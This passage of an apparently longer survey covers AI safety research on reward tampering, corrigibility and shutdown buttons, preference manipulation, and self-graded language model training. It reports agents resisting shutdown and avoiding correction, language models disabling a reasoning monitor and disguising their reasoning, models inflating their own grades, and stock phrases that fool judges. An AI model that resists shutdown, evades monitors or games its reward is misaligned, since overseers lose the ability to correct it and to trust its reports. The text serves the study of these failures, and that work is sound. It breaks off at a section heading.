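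A riggable learning process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the banker's reward is worth 10 and the doctor's 1, the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either function. The child asks the mother, because that gives it 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would give it 1. Yet asking the father is better by both reward functions, since it would give 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a dominated choice if its learning process is unriggable, but that if the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions will lead the agent to make one.

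One experiment used agents trained on a small grid containing a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. A parent's answer, "banker" or "doctor", set the agent's reward function. In one test the mother was certain to say "banker". The agent walked to her and back before taking the money and earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 by the banker's function. In another test both parents were certain to say "doctor". The agent avoided them and took the money, because until it asked, it valued the money by an even mixture of the two functions, at 4.9. By the doctor's function, taking the money earned −0.1.

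Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it must instead maximise the function that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. The remedy worked on the grid, but partly because the researchers chose a default policy of walking to the mother and counted her answer as correct. It also conflicts with letting people make corrections. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance.

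### Tracing the incentive to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for these incentives by drawing causal diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's decisions, the state of the world, the reward function and the reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Without such a chain, the agent has no incentive to influence it, however capable the agent is. With one, the agent may still have no incentive, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists.

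In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially favours rocks by mistake. A user corrects the function if the agent walks past. The grid also has two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the agent's action to the later reward function and then to the reward.

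One way to break that chain is to have the agent score the future by its present reward function. But if the agent also foresees that a new function would change its later actions, as the realistic agent does, a second chain runs from its present action to the later reward function, then to its later actions, and then to results that it scores by its present function. This agent leaves the tiles alone but keeps away from the user. An agent that plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions, like the ignorant agent, has neither chain, so it neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user. The training algorithm may determine which kind a developer gets. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent will really take, seem to produce the realistic kind, and Q-learning, which assumes the best available action, seems to produce the ignorant kind.

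An agent can also falsify its own inputs, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Everitt and colleagues consider six remedies for the two problems.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present reward, changes foreseen | The agent scores plans by its present reward function and predicts how changes would affect its conduct | It has a reason to prevent corrections |
| Present reward, changes ignored | As above, but it plans as if no change will affect its conduct | It doesn't guard the function against accidents, and may make a later goal unachievable |
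| Direct learning | It treats feedback as evidence about what people really want | Designers must specify how feedback relates to wants; if they get this wrong, it may dismiss valid corrections |
| Counterfactual reward | It pursues the reward function that people would have given it under a safe default policy | It may ignore a correction that people would not have made under the default |
| Reward based on the whole history | The function sees all past actions and observations, so it can withhold reward after tampering | Such a function is hard to write |
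| Reward based on beliefs | The function scores what the agent believes about the world instead of raw observations | The function must interpret those beliefs correctly |

The first four remedies address changes to the reward function and the last two address false inputs, so a designer would need to combine them. Both learning remedies give the agent an incentive to seek more information, which is usually good but could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

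These results rest on assumptions that often fail, mainly that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people can see it, the agent may have an incentive to change it to win their cooperation, as in the bargains Miller and colleagues describe. The most useful proposal for bounded adaptivity is an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though nobody will ever alter its learning process. Such an agent has no incentive to stop people from replacing that process if it goes wrong.

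### Why a shutdown button is hard to design

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask in *Corrigibility* how a capable agent could have no incentive to resist correction. A corrigible agent, in their sense, accepts correction without resisting or manipulating people. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage, and when it builds new systems or modifies itself, it preserves people's ability to correct it.

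They argue that adding penalties for deception doesn't produce such an agent, because an agent that wants to mislead its programmers will search for ways to do so that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

Making the agent uncertain about its goal helps in some cases. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, accepts that an agent unsure of its objective will prefer to defer to people, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the people are fairly rational. Such an agent learns from a press of the button that it was about to do something wrong. But Soares and colleagues point out that the uncertainty may be about the wrong thing. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to express dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent will want to learn whether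 opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them.

A correct goal may not stop an agent from steering its overseers. Clark argues that an agent that values everyone's welfare has no reason to remove people, but may still have a reason to manage the few who can override it. If only ten people out of eight billion can do so, controlling their judgement barely lowers total welfare. This argument assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected to make mistakes would consider the loss of its overseers harmful.

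Soares and colleagues study the problem in its simplest form, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal $U_N$ and a shutdown goal $U_S$, which takes over if someone presses the button. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will try to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it may deliberately cause harm so that people press it. Making the two values equal works only until the agent's prospects change, for example because it wins a lottery.

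Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the payment continually. If $a_1$ is what the agent does before anyone decides about the button, the agent receives $U_S + f(a_1)$ after a press, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term gives the agent the reward it would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any reward merely to make a press more or less likely.

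The version that Soares and colleagues analyse fails in two other ways. First, the agent has no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because $f$ compensates it for whatever it loses under $U_S$.

The second, odder failure is that the agent may arrange to be shut down after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It acts as though being shut down after tails prevented the coin from landing tails.

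Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still open, and some of their requirements remain in dispute. One is that an agent must not cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this rule because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Vincent Conitzer goes further by proposing an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. Any such design must address the risk that the agent will do harm to provoke people into shutting it down.

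### A goal that expects its own revision

A more ambitious idea is to give an agent a goal that includes its own improvement. An agent resists a revision to its utility function if it scores the revision with the old function, and wireheads if it uses the new one. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain suggest that designers instead specify a process that produces a series of ever better utility functions $U_1, U_2, \dots$, and tell the agent to maximise the limit of the series.

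One such process might simulate a group of human minds that spend years working out what people value, then pass their notes to the next group. Nobody needs to run the process. It only defines the limit, which the agent can estimate by any method. The agent would have reason to learn more, keep its options open while unsure, and treat its current estimate as provisional.

This is close to an uninfluenceable process, since the limit is a fixed fact that the agent can discover but not change. But the limit is fixed only if the process contains all the information it needs. If the simulated minds ask for a survey of real people, the agent can influence the survey and thus the limit. A reader of the essay objected that most of the difficulty has moved to choosing a process that converges on human values, which seems right. Skalse and Shovelain also want their agent to resist attempts to point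 it at anything other than the limit, so if designers chose the wrong process, the agent would resist the correction.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a recipe for converting almost any goal into one that accepts updates through designated channels. The recipe changes how the agent scores its actions, without trying to find the right goal.

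1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Each action now has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it accepts (1) or refuses (0) any update that arrives meanwhile. An agent that can refuse at no cost has no reason to pay for some other way of blocking updates.
2. Make the agent care only about the score of its next action. That score is a prediction of how well the action will serve the original goal $G$ in the long run, so the agent still acts with the future in mind.
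3. Calculate the score as though the agent refused updates, even if it accepts them. Accepting now costs it nothing.
4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting.
5. Pay the score after the agent has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, so that the action cannot alter the score.

For an action $a$ in state $s$, the new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

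where $i$ records whether the agent accepts, and $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the predicted long-run value of the same action with refusal.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct route crosses a tile that sends a shutdown request 90% of the time. Taking a detour to a button that disables the tile reduces the reward by 1. The values below assume a bonus of 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
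| --- | --- | --- |
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent has an incentive to refuse shutdown. If designers only forbid refusal, the agent takes the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes directly and accepts shutdown, as the designers want.

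The transformation also avoids the problem in the coin-and-arm example. Utility indifference depends on what the agent can expect given that nobody presses the button, which the arm changes. Hudson's score depends instead on what the agent would get if it refused to shut down, which is still 0 after tails. An agent that builds the arm can therefore expect a score of 5 minus what it loses by building it.

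Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it did before. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. It also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal lies behind it, which excludes cases where people treat an agent differently because of its goals. Blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it is indifferent between blocking the update and leaving it alone. Hudson adds a penalty for creating new agents that are incorrigible, but this assumes a known list of the actions that would create them. An agent may also do damage before anyone requests an update, or block a request by accident.

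In the first grid experiment, an agent had to cross two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. When both were active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown through the designated channel in 89% of 64 training runs. That tile sent a shutdown request 90% of the time, so the agent accepted nearly every request it received. No other method exceeded 10%. Agents that could not refuse shutdown requests pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

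The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Before the main training, every agent practised on episodes in which it refused shutdown. Even a reward of 128 for accepting, four times the reward for reaching the goal, didn't undo this habit, so those agents' result reflects their training more than their incentive.

In the second experiment, which gives a fairer picture, an agent collected fruit. Collecting certain fruit triggered an update that would make the agent pickier. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted 98% of updates, and an agent with a large reward for accepting them accepted 96%. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted 95% and the agent with the large reward accepted 74%. An ordinary agent accepted about 5%.

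Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using 64 coding problems whose tests a program could pass only by cheating. The prompts told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it noticed cheating. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about as often, as intended, because the transformation keeps the original goal. But the new prompt told them to leave the monitor on while acting as though they would disable it. The experiment therefore shows that these models follow that instruction, but not whether training on the transformed reward would give a language model the same disposition.

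### When the agent changes what people want

Even a perfectly corrigible agent takes its corrections from people it may have influenced. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. Each step then has several possible scores, because the person may rate it differently at different times.

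In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores them −100 at first, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of them at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur has a positive total by the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), so it converts him. Recommender systems trained on clicks with reinforcement learning add up reactions in this way.

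Scoring by Bob's original preferences protects him only if he doesn't already believe the conspiracy theories. If he does, the system has a reason to keep him believing them even if he later wants to stop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry about societies, because systems that hold people to their past preferences fall behind as norms change. Original preferences can also make someone miserable. Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would later score each step at −10.

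Letting the final self decide is worse, because the system may then do anything that the person will approve of afterwards. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human comparisons, in which people judge an answer after reading it and flattery in the answer can sway them. Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. A system that looks one step ahead has no time to benefit from converting Bob, but it will still serve clickbait, which brings immediate reward but reduces trust later.

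Another option is to use the preferences people would have had without the system, which is close to Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual remedy. This rules out systems that help people improve their preferences, as a good tutor or therapist might, and it can still push Derek into poetry. If the system is forbidden to change how anyone's preferences develop, often no action is allowed. Designers could instead treat one set of preferences as correct, but they would have to justify the choice.

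Carroll and colleagues propose the last of the eight options they compare. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as having no system. It then chooses an allowed policy such that no other allowed policy would make one self better off without making another worse off. This rules out harm by any self's standard, but in Bob's case the only policy allowed is to do nothing.

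They doubt that a better formula would solve the problem, because the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. If the system pushed Bob toward exercise that he hated at first and later valued, instead of conspiracy theories, many would want it to persist. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know why someone's moral preferences changed before deciding whether a system should follow them. A change that comes from careful thought deserves more weight than one that comes from overlooking information.

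*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much an AI system may influence a person's preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, and caps both the difference that may build up over time and the shift allowed in a single step. These caps would slow Bob's conversion without anyone having to decide whether his old or new preferences are right. They would slow a good teacher's influence just as much, and someone still has to choose the baseline.

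## What happens when a model grades its own work

A model that grades its own answers in training has no human raters to influence. This kind of training has brought large gains, but it has also led models to give high marks to wrong answers, sometimes later in the same run that brought the gains.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave the method its name. They trained Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers to users' questions and 1,630 examples of grading an answer out of 5. A model wrote the example gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. They then ran a loop:

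1. A fixed model writes new questions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each question.
3. The same model grades every answer three times against five criteria, such as relevance and clarity, and the procedure averages the grades.
4. Training shifts the model towards the answer with the highest grade and away from the one with the lowest.

The updated model does the answering and grading in the next round. No new human judgement enters after the starting examples.

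Two rounds of training on its own grades raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 questions also showed improvement. The model became slightly better at grading too, and its agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the training added no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows grading instructions better.

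Some of the gain may be superficial, because the answers more than doubled in length and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning. The grades also depended heavily on the wording of the grading instructions. With a different wording, an early version of the model agreed with people 27% of the time instead of 65%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop.

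### When the grade is the reward

In that loop, the model gains nothing by giving every answer full marks, because training uses only the differences between grades. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies a cruder setup in which the model writes an answer, grades it, and receives the grade as its reward.

They first prove a short lemma about when manipulating a measurement beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the lemma has three conditions:

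- some action $a_w$ always produces a measured reward of 1, however well or badly the task is going;
- honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1;
- $a_w$ is available in every state.

An agent that always chooses $a_w$ earns the highest total possible, $V = 1/(1-\gamma)$, just as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does with "always 1". An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $V$ from the next step onwards, which is worth $\gamma V$ now. Since $V = 1 + \gamma V$, manipulating the measurement beats honest work by at least

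$$(1 + \gamma V) - (r_{\text{task}} + \gamma V) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

A model that grades its own work easily meets the conditions, because it can always give itself a 1. If honest work earns 0.6 a step, manipulating the measurement gains it at least 0.4 more each time.

The lemma describes an optimal agent, but training may never find the optimal policy. Africa and Ting therefore trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the first arm, an outside measure supplied the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The two self-grading arms used the same prompts, so any difference between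 them comes from the link between grade and reward.

When Llama was rewarded with its own grades, its reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. When training ignored the grades, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other tasks.

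More than half of the inflation on summaries therefore arose without any incentive, and the incentive added about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. The outside measure, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. An honest grader could give such a summary 0.7 where ROUGE gives it 0.2. The choice of measure is less likely to explain the fall in Llama's accuracy, because every arm was scored with the same one.

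Inflating grades did not always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. A model also doesn't need to understand its reward to learn to inflate grades. High grades came with high rewards, so training strengthened the habit of writing them, as Turner's account of reinforcement would predict. If grades no longer affect reward, training stops strengthening that habit, though Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway if it recognised that they affect whether people deploy it.

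### Wrong answers that pass

When a model trains on its own grades, its answers can shift towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, even if training never rewards giving a high grade. Zhou (2026) measured this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote answers, judged them without an answer key, and was trained on its own judgments. Zhou kept the key for an audit hidden from the model both as writer and as judge. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which lowered its accuracy.

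After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but judges found them harder to reject. Zhou showed these wrong answers to other models, including some from different developers. One run gave the following results.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
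| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a panel of judges from different families is a natural safeguard. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers. Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised that to 73%, and a larger judge that had played no part in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the inflation disappeared, so the judge's verdicts caused it, not the training algorithm.

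A little algebra shows which models are exposed. Let $A$ be the writer's accuracy, $F$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $M$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is

$$\big[A(1-M) + (1-A)F\big] - A = (1-A)F - AM \;\le\; 1-A.$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 0.80, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap was only 0.09.

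The 0.74 therefore comes from a model that Zhou deliberately handicapped. The effect also appeared without the handicap, when a smaller model wrote programs with full reasoning and Zhou used that model's own verdicts to select the best of 16 attempts at each problem. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%. But two of five training runs with Gemma as both writer and judge showed no inflation.

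### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is grading. With this step, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though the other answer was in view the whole time. When it was only told to work out the problem independently and to reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9%.

This probably happens because a judge that sees a plausible answer first tends to reproduce it. A judge whose own answer does not depend on the one under review accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it accepts at most a share $1 - s$ of wrong answers, where $s$ is its accuracy on those problems. Here $s$ was about 0.93, so an independent judge should have accepted no more than about 7%. The judge accepted 71.9%, so it was not working independently, whatever its instructions.

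Zhou also trained the model with a stricter reward, for which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the stricter grading stopped the reward from rising falsely but didn't teach the model much.

However, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the same model solved only 20% as a writer banned from reasoning. At the real limit of a model's ability, the judge would be no better than the writer. If it solved only 30% of the problems, it could accept up to 70% of wrong answers and still be within the bound. Similarly, in the programming test, committing first cut the gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23, but slightly widened that of a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer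 that a program can match exactly, which a research report doesn't have. Another remedy, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), is to train a second model to criticise answers before the judge decides.

### Gains first, collapse later

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the same mathematics problems and a model of the same size, but let the model reason before answering. They asked the model, with its current weights, whether each answer was correct, and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the answer key.

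As training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The model's reasoning filled with stock phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and with repetitions of the final answer. Averaging in the verdicts of three other models smoothed the curve, but accuracy collapsed in the same way.

The two experiments are consistent if training favors the easier way to raise the reward. Rentschler and Roberts' model could become right more often, and at first that was the easiest way to get a "yes". Zhou's model couldn't get more answers right by reasoning, so making wrong answers more plausible was nearly the only way left to raise its reward. By the end of the long run, few right answers remained to gain, but the stock phrases still raised the reward. High accuracy at the start is therefore not much protection. Zhou's ceiling of $1 - A$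 holds at every moment, but it rises if training lowers $A$.

Part of the danger is that the model gets worse at grading. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues ran Yuan and colleagues' loop on questions that test whether a model answers safely, and measured how often the model's grades of its own answers agreed with GPT-5's. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement started at 84.8%, and three rounds of the loop raised the share of good answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

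Zhu and colleagues then flipped some of the correct grades to test how much error the loop could tolerate. With agreement at 80.6%, the gain shrank to 0.3 points. At 72.1%, the share of good answers fell by 13.3 points. Nearly all of this loss, 12.8 points, came after the first round, when the model judged with updated weights that the bad grades had helped train. When a frozen copy did the judging instead, the further loss was only 0.1 points.

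These thresholds apply to one model on one task, and GPT-5 makes mistakes too. But the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which began at 71.8% agreement, collapsed without interference. Its share of good answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds of ordinary training.

### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a self-rewarding loop can be stable. The proof uses a simpler reward than a written grade, namely the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to the answer. The model therefore gets a higher reward for answers it was already likely to write.

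Let $y_T^*$ be the most likely answer of the model $\pi_T$ that results from $T$ rounds, with $n$ pairs of sampled answers in each. The theorem bounds the share of questions on which the model gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right]$$

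The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, not a discount factor, and $c$ is the smallest probability that the top answer ever has. $\kappa_0$ measures how uncertain the model is at the start. If the model gives its top answer a probability of 10% on every question, $\kappa_0$ is 10. The theorem assumes that $\gamma$ and $c$ stay above zero throughout, that the penalty for moving away from the previous model is small, and that the family of models contains the best solution to the training problem.

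The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so an undecided start soon stops mattering. The remainder falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This explains why several rounds can succeed where one would fail, and why gains come early and then level off.

But the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident in the answer it already rates most likely, whether or not that answer is correct. Without sampling error, each round raises the probability of every answer to some power above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and the model gives one answer 60% and another 40%. Over three rounds, the probability of the first answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The model's chance of being right therefore rises from 60% to 96% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 40% to 4% if the second is.

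The theorem's bound is also too loose to be useful for long texts such as research reports, because any exact wording has a tiny probability and $c$ is therefore close to zero.

Experiments with rewards based on a model's own confidence show the same dependence on the starting point. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found early gains followed by collapse in every such method it tested. The gains came where the model's confidence matched correctness, and training mostly strengthened the model's existing preferences on each problem. However, training that strengthened an error on one problem could still correct an error on another.

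Self-consistency training samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the others. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out when to expect collapse in this kind of training. They model a single question with $n$ possible answers and reward each answer by the probability that another sample matches it. A second term, with strength $e$, pulls the model towards giving all answers equal probability.

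- If $e < 1/n$, the model almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start.
- If $e > \frac{n}{4(n-1)}$, it ends up giving every answer the same probability.
- Between these limits, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

With ten possible answers, the limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. Below the lower limit, the model settles on one answer, and above the upper limit, it guesses. Without such a term, as in ordinary self-consistency training, the theory predicts collapse. Whether collapse helps depends on whether the most common answer was right.

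Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order. It can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer the most common. They tested this on 128 harder mathematics problems, chosen so that the most common initial answer was wrong on half of them. Ordinary training raised the chance that a single attempt was right from 35% to 48%, but between 66% and 79% of the problems that could still collapse did so. A bonus for rare answers almost eliminated collapse. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right 71% of the time, compared with 56% without it, but a single attempt was right only about 37% of the time. Training needs a signal that distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones, such as a program that checks the answer, to make the right one the most common.

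### What makes an anchor work

An anchor is a source of evaluation that the system cannot influence, mixed into its training signal. Rentschler and Roberts used known answers as an anchor by putting the correct answer to some questions into the evaluator's prompt before asking whether the model's answer was right. When they did this for 10% of questions, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run that had previously ended in collapse. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

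The form of the reward may help explain the surprising result that 1% is enough. Suppose the stock phrases have raised the evaluator's probability of "yes" to 0.99 for right and wrong answers alike. Each answer then earns about −0.01, and because training compares answers to the same question, the model learns almost nothing from them. On a question with a known answer, a wrong answer might get a probability of 0.01 and earn −4.6. One such question can outweigh hundreds of others. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation. If it is right, 1% may not be enough when the rewards for each question are rescaled to the same spread, a common practice that would remove most of the difference between questions.

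It also matters that only the evaluator saw the known answers. Otherwise, the model could have identified the questions that had them and answered carefully only on those. The known answers would then probably have protected only the questions they covered.

Large developers have adopted similar mixtures. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict how a computer will respond to an action, and used a separate language model as a judge to score the predictions. The model learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised its scores without making them more accurate. The team combined the judge's scores with automatic checks of correctness in a ratio of nine to one, restricted what the judge could see, and had it mark predictable content by exact match. The team credits the automatic checks with reducing reward hacking,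 but does not report how much each of the three changes contributed.

Neither a frozen judge nor a panel of judges is a sufficient anchor. Freezing a judge stops it from deteriorating, and deterioration accounted for most of the damage in Zhu and colleagues' test. But a frozen judge keeps its blind spots, and the model can learn to exploit them with longer training. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiments, accuracy peaked and then declined under two of the frozen evaluators from other developers. Panels failed in both studies that tried them, because different models accept many of the same wrong answers. The model can also change a frozen judge's verdict by rewording a wrong answer. Checking against known answers avoids this weakness, because an answer of 15 won't match a correct answer of 12 however it is worded. A judge gets some of the same protection by writing down its own answer before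 grading, as long as it can solve the problem.

An anchor also protects only what it measures, and it can fail to protect even that. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about a text, with one reward for matching the known answer and another for the model's own verdict on whether the text supported its answer. Compared with using only the first reward, using both raised accuracy from 62% to 70% on a separate test of whether answers follow the text even when it contradicts common knowledge. But it lowered average accuracy on the original kinds of question from 62% to 57%. The first reward measured this accuracy directly but didn't prevent the loss, because the second reward pushed training in the opposite direction.

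For the research assistant, a program could check that every cited page exists and contains the figures attributed to it. Adding that check to the reward would penalize invented citations, but the assistant could still learn to write reports that its judge wrongly marks as covering the main disagreement among experts. To prevent that, the company would need reports on questions where experts had already written down the disagreement, and it would have to keep those notes where the assistant could not read them.

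## What models did when they could edit their reward or their rules

Hiding the experts' notes is worthwhile only if the assistant would misuse them. Since 2024, researchers have given models access to their reward code, the records behind their scores, their weights or their written principles. The interpretation of the results depends on why the model made a change. Some researchers invited the change, and others first trained the model to exploit its reward. In a few cases, the model acted without any encouragement.

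### An agent that improves its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, asked a coding agent to improve itself. The agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent may rewrite the program, but the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then scores the new version on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code. No person approves a change before it takes effect.

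The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice and use test scores instead, so whether a change counts as beneficial depends on what the tests measure.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. In a separate run, its success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The agent could not edit the procedure that chose which versions to develop further. The researchers also tested the best agents with models and tasks not used in their development.

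| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, using o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

An agent that had only found a weakness in one test would probably not have improved on the others, so most of the gain looks real.

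### A perfect score with the problem unsolved

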